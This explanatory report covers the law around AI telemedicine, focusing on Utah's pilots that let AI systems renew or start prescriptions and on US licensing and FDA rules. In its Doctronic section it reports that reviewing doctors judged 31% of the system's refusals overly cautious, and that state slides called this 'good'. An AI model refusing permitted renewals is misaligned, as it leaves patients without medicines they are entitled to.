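# AI telemedicine: gaps in the law, differences between countries, and what procedures and legal guidelines would need to cover

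## AI telemedicine and the laws that touch it

Telemedicine is health care that a provider gives to a patient in another place using information and communication technology. Examples include a video appointment with a family doctor and sending a photograph of a rash to a dermatologist. In AI telemedicine, an AI system does part of the clinical work, such as taking the history, sorting urgent cases from the rest, suggesting a diagnosis or selecting a medicine. Most countries have no statute written for this kind of care, so it falls under older laws made for human professionals, products, records and injuries. How well those laws fit depends largely on how much of the work the software does.

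### Four degrees of AI involvement

Suppose a woman who has pain when urinating contacts an online clinic from home. At the lowest degree, support to a clinician, an AI system transcribes her video call with a doctor and lists possible causes on the doctor's screen. The doctor asks the questions and makes the decision. In intake and triage, a chatbot questions her before any clinician joins. If she reports fever and back pain, which can point to a kidney infection, the chatbot sends her to same-day care. Otherwise, it puts her in the ordinary queue.

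The software can go further and recommend a treatment for a clinician to sign off. It takes the history, concludes that she probably has a simple bladder infection and fills in a prescription for an antibiotic, which a doctor approves or refuses after reading the file. The highest degree is a decision issued without prior review. The system sends the prescription to the pharmacy itself, and a clinician may look at the case the next day, check only one such case in twenty, or never see it.

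Some of these boundaries are less clear in practice. A chatbot that tells the woman to drink water and wait has in effect decided her case, because a clinician may never open her file. A doctor's signature may not mean careful review either, since a doctor who approves several hundred drafts in a shift probably reads few of them closely. Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, and expect the risk to grow when a system moves from answering questions to taking actions.

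Software was making medical decisions without a clinician's review before today's language models existed. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products, cleared a program that screens for diabetic eye disease and gives its result without a clinician's interpretation, according to *Lifecycle regulation of artificial intelligence and machine learning–based software devices in medicine* (2019). That program does one narrow task, but Utah has since signed agreements that let AI systems renew and write prescriptions.

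Diagnostic ability is also much less of an obstacle than it was. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a test in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of medical experts and decides step by step what to ask and which tests to order. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency department records, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%, respectively.

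How these figures were produced affects whether they apply to remote care. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the work, objected that most evaluations give a model a fixed case description or a multiple-choice question. In their test, the physician or the system starts with a few facts and has to request the rest. One AI system answers from the original record, and another compares the final diagnosis with the documented one. That is closer to a consultation, but a patient at home may forget to mention a medicine, misjudge a fever or have no way to get a blood test that evening. As EconoTimes pointed out in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the study also compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians rather than specialist teams and did not measure patient outcomes. Microsoft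 plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has given no start date. An earlier *Science* study, described in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), used actual emergency cases from that hospital. An OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors on those cases, but the patients had come to a hospital, where staff could examine them.

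### Four bodies of law in one consultation

Professional licensure regulates people. A state licenses a person to practise medicine or nursing after training and examination, and the licence is normally valid only in that state. A licensing board can investigate licence holders, impose conditions on them and withdraw their licences. When a doctor uses AI for support, the board can treat the software as another instrument and hold the doctor accountable. If the software prescribes by itself, the clinic needs a prescriber of record, a licensed clinician in whose name the prescription is issued. Without one, the service risks a charge of practising medicine without a licence.

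Medical device law regulates a product and, through it, the manufacturer. It covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. Manufacturers of riskier products must show evidence of safety and performance before sale and have continuing duties afterwards. Coverage depends largely on the intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer declares. A company that presents its chatbot as a source of general information may therefore stay outside device law even if patients use it to diagnose themselves. Device law also barely regulates the consultation itself, such as who may prescribe or when a patient needs a physical examination.

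Portincasa and colleagues explain that the FDA historically cleared devices on the assumption that they would not change, which does not hold for software that learns from new data. The agency now lets manufacturers describe future updates so that one review can cover them. The EU's AI Act instead adds its own duties to the existing device rules.

Data protection law regulates whoever holds the patient's data. The clinic, the company that supplies the AI model and the firm that runs the servers may all receive the woman's answers. Each needs a lawful ground for using them, has to keep them secure and may face limits on sending them abroad. A service can meet all these requirements and still give dangerous advice. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does apply to some clinical decisions, because it gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant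 decisions based solely on automated processing. This is directly relevant to prescriptions that no human reviews, but the article protects human involvement and does not test medical competence.

Liability law deals with the wrongdoer after harm has occurred. In a typical negligence claim, the patient has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent professional and so caused her injury. She may also have a claim against the manufacturer of a defective product, often without proving carelessness. Software has no assets and no legal personality, so any claim must be brought against an individual or an organisation.

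Now suppose the software sends the woman an antibiotic, but she has a kidney infection that needed different treatment. The licensing board finds that the doctor never saw the case, or that no doctor was involved. The device regulator finds that the product performed within its specifications, which allow for some errors. The data protection authority finds nothing wrong. A court has to decide whether the doctor, the clinic or the developer is liable, with no settled measure of what a competent machine would have done. A human practitioner who made the same mistake would answer to one board under one standard of care, but no single authority is responsible for judging whether the software is fit to practise.

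A regulatory gap exists when no rule in force covers a question that arises in practice, or when two rules conflict on it. Remote care easily produces such conflicts because the patient, the clinic and the software company may be in three countries, each with its own licences and device approvals.

Some American scholars want to close the gap through licensing. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) note that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks, while clinicians already use general language models to support diagnosis and treatment. They discuss the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress that would let AI systems prescribe without human sign-off, and raise the idea of licensing clinical AI much as states license clinicians. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania,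 describes their proposal in *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable while a system holds a restricted license, and developers would become liable as it gains autonomy in lower-risk functions.

Licensing an AI system would finally require somebody to judge its fitness to practise. But licensing is designed for a stable individual, whereas a developer can change the software for every patient overnight, and one flaw can recur across thousands of consultations before a board hears a complaint. A licensing scheme would therefore need some of the rules of device law, especially control over updates.

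### Standard operating procedures and other kinds of rule

A clinic that offers AI telemedicine has to settle many of these matters itself, usually through a standard operating procedure (SOP). An SOP is a written protocol that specifies who does what, in what order and within what limits, and what staff must record. It differs from a law, a professional guideline and a technical standard in who writes it and how binding it is.

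| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What it might contain for the urinary infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature, or an agency with delegated power | Everyone within its scope, on pain of legal sanction | Only a licensed prescriber may issue an antibiotic |
| Professional guideline | A medical society or health agency | Usually nobody directly, though boards and courts may treat it as evidence of good practice | Which antibiotic to choose, and for how many days |
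| Technical standard | A standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization | Companies that adopt it, or that a law or contract obliges to follow it | How the manufacturer documents and tests a software update |
| SOP | The clinic, hospital or company that runs the service | Its own staff and contractors | The system stops if the patient reports fever or pregnancy, and a doctor takes over within an hour |

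The four interact. A law may require a clinic to have an SOP, and the SOP may copy its medical content from a guideline. If a clinic breaks its own protocol, an injured patient can use that as strong evidence against it.

For AI systems that take actions, Portincasa and colleagues call for explicit limits on autonomy, human authorisation of clinically consequential steps, logs of intermediate steps, fail-safe mechanisms and monitoring after deployment. A clinic can write all of these into its standard operating procedures without new legislation, but it cannot use those procedures to authorise something the law prohibits. If the law reserves prescribing to licensed people, an unreviewed AI prescription is unlawful however careful the clinic's protocol is. A protocol between a clinic and its staff also cannot settle which country's rules protect the patient.

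### What European governments report

The broadest evidence on how far national law has caught up with AI in health care comes from a survey by the European office of the World Health Organization (WHO). Fifty of the region's 53 member states, some of which are in Central Asia, answered it between June 2024 and March 2025. WHO/Europe's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* (2025) groups the questions into strategy, the workforce and other stakeholders, legal rules, data governance, uses of AI and barriers to adoption.

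Many countries adopted AI in health care before setting rules on who is liable for its mistakes. According to WHO/Europe's summary of the results, *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025), 32 countries (64%) already used AI-assisted diagnostics and half had introduced chatbots for patients. Only four countries (8%) had liability standards for AI in health, so at least 28 of the countries using AI-assisted diagnostics had no liability standards specific to AI.

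Legal uncertainty was the barrier to adoption that countries named most often. UN News' *UN calls for legal safeguards for AI in healthcare* reports that 43 of 50 countries named it and 39 named cost. At least 32 countries must therefore have named both, so WHO/Europe's statement that 86% named legal uncertainty as the primary barrier is too strong. Nearly all the countries regarded clear liability rules for manufacturers, deployers and users as a key way to help adoption.

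In April 2026 the office published a closer look at the EU, WHO/Europe's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* (2026). It uses the same survey, so it shows no change over time. A summary with the same title from UNRIC, the UN's regional information centre, reports that 74% of the 27 EU states (20 countries) used AI in diagnostics and 63% (17 countries) used chatbots. Subtracting these from the regional totals leaves 12 of the 23 other respondents with AI diagnostics and 8 with chatbots, or roughly half and a third. Both uses were therefore more common in the EU than among the other respondents. UNRIC adds that clinicians in the EU remain legally responsible for decisions supported by technologies they may not fully understand.

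A survey of governments is good evidence of what they have enacted and what worries them, but poor evidence of what happens to patients. A country counts as a user of AI diagnostics whether one hospital has bought a tool or all of them have. Where there is no AI liability standard, an injured patient can still bring a claim under general negligence and product law, but nobody can say with confidence how a court would apply them. A government could cite legal uncertainty in favour of either stricter or looser rules, so a complaint about it does not show which the government wants. Health Policy Watch's *European Commission Moves to Ease AI Rules* reported the WHO warning alongside the Commission's plans to loosen its AI rules.

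The figures also cover AI in health care in general. According to WHO/Europe, the diagnostic tools are mostly used for imaging and detection, where a clinician normally reads the result, and the chatbots support patient engagement. Both uses are towards the lower end of AI involvement. WHO/Europe stopped collecting answers in March 2025, before Microsoft published the earlier version of its MAI-DxO study.

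## Utah: agreements that let AI renew and write prescriptions

AI systems in Utah can renew prescriptions and make some first diagnoses because the state has agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the companies that run them. In 2024 the legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and authorized it to sign regulatory mitigation agreements. Each agreement is a time-limited contract that suspends enforcement of named state rules for one company and one use. The office needs the consent of the agency that regulates the activity, which in medicine is the Division of Professional Licensing. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main aim is to gather evidence on whether a rule needs to change. The legislature or the responsible agency would still have to make any change.

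The office used the power modestly at first. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* records a December 2024 contract for a teenage mental wellness app. The contract gave the company 30 days to correct any conversation that strayed into therapy requiring a licence. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* mentions another agreement, with Dentacor, on helping to diagnose certain dental conditions. The office then made an agreement on prescribing with Doctronic, a company that offers a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors.

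### What Utah agreed not to enforce

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is labeled a draft, but it has signatures from all three parties, dated 23 and 24 October 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce made the deal public on 6 January 2026 in a news release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

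The division promised that for 12 months it would not pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its system authorised a renewal, as long as the company kept to its protocol. It made a similar promise to the company's clinicians. The division will not treat it as unprofessional conduct when a doctor's name appears on a renewal because the doctor relied on the system without direct contact with the patient.

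The agreement also loosens telehealth law. A remote provider in Utah normally has to document the patient's history and symptoms and be able to make referrals. Doctronic's system meets those duties by following the company's own workflow. It does not have to produce the medical record that telehealth patients can ordinarily obtain. Doctronic promised to log every decision point, but a patient who later wants to prove a mistake would have to get much of the evidence from the company.

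The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its answers to the public that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement, in which the division expressly agrees not to enforce some of those standards against the named prescriber, though only for acting in that role. The patient can still sue that doctor.

All other law still applies, including the rules on privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure. Before a renewal chat begins, Doctronic must tell patients that they are talking to an AI, explain how it will use their data and give them a contact for complaints to the state. It may not sell the data or use them for advertising, even in anonymised form. Every month, it reports to the office on renewals accepted and refused and on how often doctors agreed. The office or Doctronic can end the arrangement at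 any time without giving a reason, and the ordinary rules then apply again.

Utah's waiver leaves federal law unchanged, because a state office can waive only its own state's rules. Doctronic is still responsible for any federal permit it needs. The summary of Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) describes both state and federal law as barring AI programs from handling prescriptions and reports that Utah waived "those requirements", but Utah had no power to waive the federal ones. The summary also reports that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene, a choice the agency can reverse.

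### How a renewal works

The agreement incorporates a protocol that Doctronic wrote. A patient first opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside service that meets a federal identity-proofing standard. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that, at launch, this step required patients to confirm they were in Utah and send a selfie and photo ID. Because each person can have only one verified identity, nobody can collect several renewals through several accounts.

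Next the patient photographs the old prescription label or the pill bottle. The software reads the drug, dose and prescriber and checks that the name matches. If it cannot do this, it declines the request and gives the patient an email address for technical support. Otherwise, it queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of prescriptions and pharmacy fills. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

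Only then does the chatbot start the medical questions, which fall into eight parts:

1. the exact drug, dose, frequency and route;
2. the condition it treats;
3. whether it is working;
4. new side effects;
5. interactions with other medicines and supplements;
6. recent illness, changes in chronic conditions, and whether the patient has had the laboratory tests that the drug calls for;
7. allergies;
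8. symptoms linked to the drug or the condition.

The earlier checks compare the patient's request with documents and records. This part relies mainly on the patient's answers, so it can miss problems the patient cannot feel, such as declining kidney function.

The system then applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or passes the case on. It can renew for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a drug or change a dose. An approved renewal goes to the pharmacy the patient chose, marked as coming from an AI system.

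The system must hand the case to a clinician when the information conflicts, the case looks too complex or the patient may be having a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any time, and pharmacists can send any renewal to a Doctronic physician. After a limited number of renewals of the same drug, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

The system may renew prescriptions only for drugs on its formulary, a closed list of about 190 medicines. The list includes contraceptives and common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances and injectable drugs.

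### When a doctor looks at the case

Under the agreement, a Utah physician had to check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy (prior review). For the next 1,000 patients, the system would issue renewals by itself and physicians would check every one afterwards (retrospective review). After that, physicians would review a sample of 5–10% each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases.

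Doctronic had to measure its concordance rate, the share of cases in which the system and the reviewing doctor reach the same decision, but the agreement sets no minimum rate that the company must reach before moving on. Utah did set minimum rates in its next renewal pilot, with Legion Health, which covers psychiatric maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs concordance above 98% in its first 250 requests and above 99% in the next 1,000. The system must also stop and call a human under certain conditions, including suicidal thoughts, signs of mania and pregnancy.

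The office later tightened Doctronic's first threshold. Each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Doctronic had presented the plan this way from the start. *Utah becomes first state to allow AI prescription refills* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2026) reported in January that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, although the signed text counted only 250 patients in all. The formulary sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If the groups match those classes, doctors must now review more than 2,000 renewals in advance, up from a few hundred.

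It also means that experience with allergy tablets no longer counts towards letting the system handle blood thinners without full prior review. Rarely requested drug groups may stay under such review for a long time, which is reasonable given that protection.

### What the agreement rates measure

Doctronic based its case for the pilot largely on *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters that the company's two founders co-wrote with others. The system and a board-certified clinician gave the same top diagnosis in 81% of encounters, and their treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. The researchers found no clinical hallucinations (invented medical content). Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the system's performance superior in 36.1% of them.

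The diagnoses differed in about 95 encounters, but the treatment plans failed to align in only about four. So in at least 91 encounters, the system and the clinician disagreed about the illness and still proposed compatible care. That is plausible for urgent care, where rest, fluids and a painkiller suit many complaints, but it makes alignment of treatment an easy test to pass. In nearly two-thirds of the disputed diagnoses, the experts did not find the system's diagnosis better than the clinician's.

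The study also tested a different task from renewing prescriptions. Urgent-care patients arrive with a new complaint, but a patient who wants a renewal already has a diagnosis and a drug, and the danger is that something has changed since the last prescription and nobody notices. A state spokesperson told Axios that Doctronic's prescription recommendations had matched those of doctors in more than 99% of cases. If that figure came from the urgent-care study, it gave the public little information about renewals.

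Agreement with a clinician is further limited as evidence of safety because the doctor and the system can make the same mistake when they see the same incomplete history. Automation bias can also raise the agreement rate if the doctor reads the system's conclusion first, and neither has information on what happened to the patient.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports more relevant figures from the pilot's first five months, released in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer wanted more information before approving, a second physician looked at the case. Counting approval by either doctor, the figure rises to 97%. The system declined to renew in the other 28%, and physicians found 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

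The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor. The second doctor saw only cases the first had objected to, so the second review could only turn objections into approvals. If the 31% applies to every refusal, the first doctor and the system agreed in about 85% of all cases. Both doctors relied on information the AI had gathered, the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since commissioned an independent evaluation.

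A better argument for the system comes from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board in which officials reported that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If doctors often differ over renewals, no system could match them all. But comparing these agreement rates properly would take a study in which two doctors judge every case independently.

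The same slides describe the system's overcaution as "good", but Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. A more permissive version would need its own test, since the published rates are for the cautious one.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the office to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They disagreed that renewing a prescription is an administrative task. In their view, a doctor must reassess the patient each time for side effects, new interactions and a dose that no longer fits, and without this, patients can stay on poor treatment for months or years.

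The state answered the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The heads of the division and the office refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They wrote that practising specialists had reviewed the plan before launch and secured changes, and that the board's role was advisory. They also complained that the board had not agreed its letter in a public meeting, but offered to share the pilot's data and consult the board on future proposals.

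The board had the stronger argument on procedure, since the state had more than ten weeks between the signatures and the launch to tell the body that licenses its doctors. The state's answer on safety was adequate for the time being, because full prior review does protect patients. But the purpose of the pilot is to remove that review, and the board's clinical objection will be strongest once that happens.

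Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded to some of the clinical objections in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Critics had objected that Doctronic renews prescriptions without seeing the patient's health record. The office conceded that a pharmacy record shows only which drugs a patient collected, whereas a health record contains laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses and discharge notes. It also conceded that this information matters most in long-term illness, which is the field Doctronic works in.

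Its defence was that ordinary practice is often no better informed. Covering doctors approve renewals from a queue, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they lack, and Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation. The comparison with emergency refills is weak, because a refill covers 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, while Doctronic can renew a prescription repeatedly. The comparison with covering doctors is stronger, because it concerns the care that many patients receive. The office cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

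The office therefore rejected a strict requirement for a health record. It recommended that Doctronic urge patients, on the first or second visit, to share their record or accept a free video appointment, and that Doctronic note the reason if they refuse both.

The formulary includes metformin, a drug for which the office's own memorandum describes kidney results as relevant. This conflicts with the office's argument that the list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. In the same document, the office proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. For three drugs that prevent blood clots (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel), it wanted questions about bleeding before every refill, current laboratory values on file and a physician visit at about day 90. It also wanted flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, removed from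 the list.

Flecainide has since been removed, along with butalbital, a barbiturate in a combination headache remedy. The later slides for the board also mention better requirements on health records and a clarified process for certain drugs. The board set up an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals before the state signs them. The state has asked the group to help assess about 40 proposals.

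### Nolla Health: a first diagnosis by AI

The acne service that opened on 5 October 2026 does more than renew prescriptions. Nolla Health, the trading name of Magic Health, runs an app that diagnoses acne and starts treatment, rather than continuing treatment a doctor has already chosen. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, runs for 12 months from the day the service became available.

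ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the process as the company explains it. An adult in Utah pays $4.99 a month, proves their identity, gives consent, answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. In 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients then check in weekly, and those who are not improving move to a clinician.

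The app may prescribe only low-risk treatments for the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not order oral medicines that act on the whole body, hormonal treatment or isotretinoin, the strong acne drug once sold as Accutane. The system must block or escalate anyone who:

- is under 18;
- is pregnant or breastfeeding;
- has a contraindication or impaired organ function;
- has severe or nodulocystic acne, the form with deep lumps and cysts.

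A case counts as severe if it scores above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment. Clinicians usually score this scale in whole numbers from 0 to 4, so the cut-off presumably applies to a score the software calculates. The other exclusions depend largely on what patients disclose, because a face scan cannot detect conditions such as pregnancy.

Patients in the acne pilot do not visit a doctor, but for the first 100 patients two licensed physicians must independently approve every prescription before it goes out, which is more human review than Doctronic's renewals received. Some press reports gave the impression that the pilot started without doctors. The headline *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) contains this error. According to the line beneath the headline of *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*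 (Vohnoutka, 2026), the app sends prescriptions "straight to pharmacies".

In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. Later, physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the doctors, no missed hard stops, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The state's FAQ describes meeting the standard "across hundreds of cases", but the company's plan puts only 100 patients in the opening stage. If the standard is applied to 100 patients, up to five disagreements would be acceptable.

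When two doctors independently judge every case, the state can compare how often they disagree with the app to how often they disagree with each other. The Doctronic data do not allow this comparison.

Nolla must report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report automatically pauses direct prescribing and returns the whole service to prior review. The state also plans for outside auditors to examine de-identified decision logs and stress-test the guardrails. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

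| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew drugs from a list of about 190 | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Diagnose acne and start topical treatment |
| Doctor reviews before issue | At first 250 patients in all, now 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, with two doctors on each case |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95% |
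| Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Continuing sample | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |

### Who answers for a mistake

A human physician is the prescriber of record for every prescription in these pilots. Injured patients can still sue, because the state has waived only its own administrative enforcement. The damages they can recover in practice depend on the company's contract with its users and on its insurance, and Utah improved its terms on both over time.

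Doctronic's signed agreement contains no insurance clause, but the company bought malpractice cover for the AI. The agreement's indemnity clause protects the state against claims arising from the pilot and gives patients no protection. Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that Doctronic would "take the risk", whether or not the AI had caused a problem.

The company's terms of service, however, limited its liability. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Another capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, so the cap for a patient on a free account was $200. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims about renewals, and the state's slides for the board list new liability terms among the improvements to the pilot.

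Nolla's contract dealt with the problem in advance. The company may not use its terms to exclude or limit liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, and the office must see those terms before launch. But the clause that preserves patients' remedies is narrower than Doctronic's. It refers to patients who suffer physical harm and excepts matters "related to the relief granted". A company could try to argue that this exception covers a claim about the lack of a licensed diagnostician, and no court has yet ruled on this.

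The state now says that a company must have malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, or insure itself, before it enrols any patients. A self-insured company pays claims from its own funds, so patients are protected only as long as it has the money. A young company might not have enough to pay a single large claim.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, credited the Doctronic pilot with meaningful safeguards. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, the commentary also found limited evidence from before deployment and unresolved questions of accountability. The later contracts partly address accountability, but they do not settle how a court would judge a doctor who signs for a decision he or she never saw.

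### Where the pilots stand

Doctronic's initial term ended in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the state extended it. The signed agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, which the company had to request at least 30 days before the term ended. The state's FAQ now lists a limit of two extensions. According to the FAQ, the office still has to decide whether to continue Doctronic's pilot. If the state did not extend the term, the waiver has lapsed and the system cannot lawfully issue renewals by itself.

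The company may not have reached that point in any case. Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in the stage where a doctor approves every renewal. It described the next stage as a check of 10% of cases, but under the agreement doctors would review all of the next 1,000 patients.

The results from the first five months remain the main published evidence. An earlier status note, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers about three months of operation. By then, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, which the office considered unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not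 yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. So the pilot has not yet shown that patients get their drugs sooner or take them more reliably, which was its purpose.

Nolla has been operating for two months. Its first stage lasts at least four weeks and its second at least eight, so sampled audits cannot begin before 28 December 2026. Utah has also signed agreements with August AI for renewals and with Expect Fitness for physical therapy assessments and exercises.

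## The United States: fifty licensing systems and one device regulator

Utah could suspend only its own rules. A company offering the same prescribing service nationwide would have to satisfy the other 49 states and, separately, the federal government. American law divides the regulation of medicine between these two levels. The FDA decides whether medical products, including software with a medical function, may go on sale. It does not regulate the practice of medicine, as *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out, which is why a doctor may prescribe an approved drug for an illness the FDA has not approved it to treat. The states decide who may practise, and their boards discipline clinicians.

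Software that interviews a patient and issues a prescription is a product that does a practitioner's job. Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the state-regulated practice of medicine, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). They would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission, and some experts think the company needs it. The company may need that permission even if its executives are right about state law.

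### Licences follow the patient

In the United States, a clinician generally needs a licence from the state where the patient is during a remote visit. *Regulation and Compliance in Telemedicine* (Ivanova, Cummins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a New York doctor whose patient goes to college in California. The doctor may see that patient online only when the patient is in New York, wherever the doctor is. A patient in New Jersey would have to drive into New York for a video call, and some patients do this, taking the call in a parked car just inside the state line. During the COVID-19 emergency, a licence from any state was enough to treat patients nationwide, but lawmakers let that exception lapse.

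The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact reduces the paperwork for doctors. A physician's home state checks the qualifications once, and other member states issue licences based on that check. The doctor still needs a separate licence in each state and answers to a separate board there. The equivalent compact for nurses lets a nurse practise in every member state on one licence. Ivanova and colleagues counted 39 states and Washington, DC in the physicians' compact and 41 states in the nurses' compact.

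Software has no such route. A compact works because its members already license doctors in much the same way, but the states have no common licence for an AI system that they could recognise. Utah's agreements would not apply in other states either.

### Which software the FDA regulates

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software that supports clinical decisions escapes device law only if it meets all four of these conditions:

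1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not mainly rely on the software.

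The FDA explains how it reads them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. The guidance is not binding, but it indicates where companies can expect enforcement.

A program that shows the doctor of the woman with the bladder infection a ranked list of suitable antibiotics, with the reasons, can meet all four conditions. If it names only one drug, it fails the third, because the FDA counts a specific output as a directive. But the agency does not intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic to a professional based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the program sent its recommendation to the woman instead of her doctor, it would be a device,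 because the FDA regulates software that advises patients or caregivers.

The guidance has no separate category for software that acts without a clinician, but under its conditions such software is almost certainly a device, because it replaces the professional's judgment and nobody reviews its reasons before the decision takes effect. Urgency can also make software a device even when a doctor is in charge, as it does for a sepsis alarm. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that automation bias grows when the user has no time to consider anything else.

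Under these conditions, whether a system in Utah counts as a device can depend on more than the state's stage of review. Nolla's acne app analyses a scan of the patient's face, and the FDA counts pictures taken for dermatology as medical images. On that reading, the app performs a device function even while two doctors approve every prescription. Doctronic's system works from patients' answers, labels and pharmacy records. While a doctor approves each renewal and can see the reasons for it, the company can argue that the system is decision support. That argument fails once doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance, even if the code stays the same.

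The FDA does not always enforce its rules against software that counts as a device. It has policies of not enforcing them against some low-risk software for patients, and it had signalled that it would not step in over Doctronic.

### What the agency has cleared so far

The FDA had cleared no autonomous prescribing service by June 2026, according to LaRocco and colleagues. The closest product it has cleared since is MODI, an app from DreaMed Diabetes, in September. MODI sends insulin dose adjustments based on continuous glucose monitor readings directly to people with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI*). Unlike Doctronic's system, MODI can change a dose, but only of insulin.

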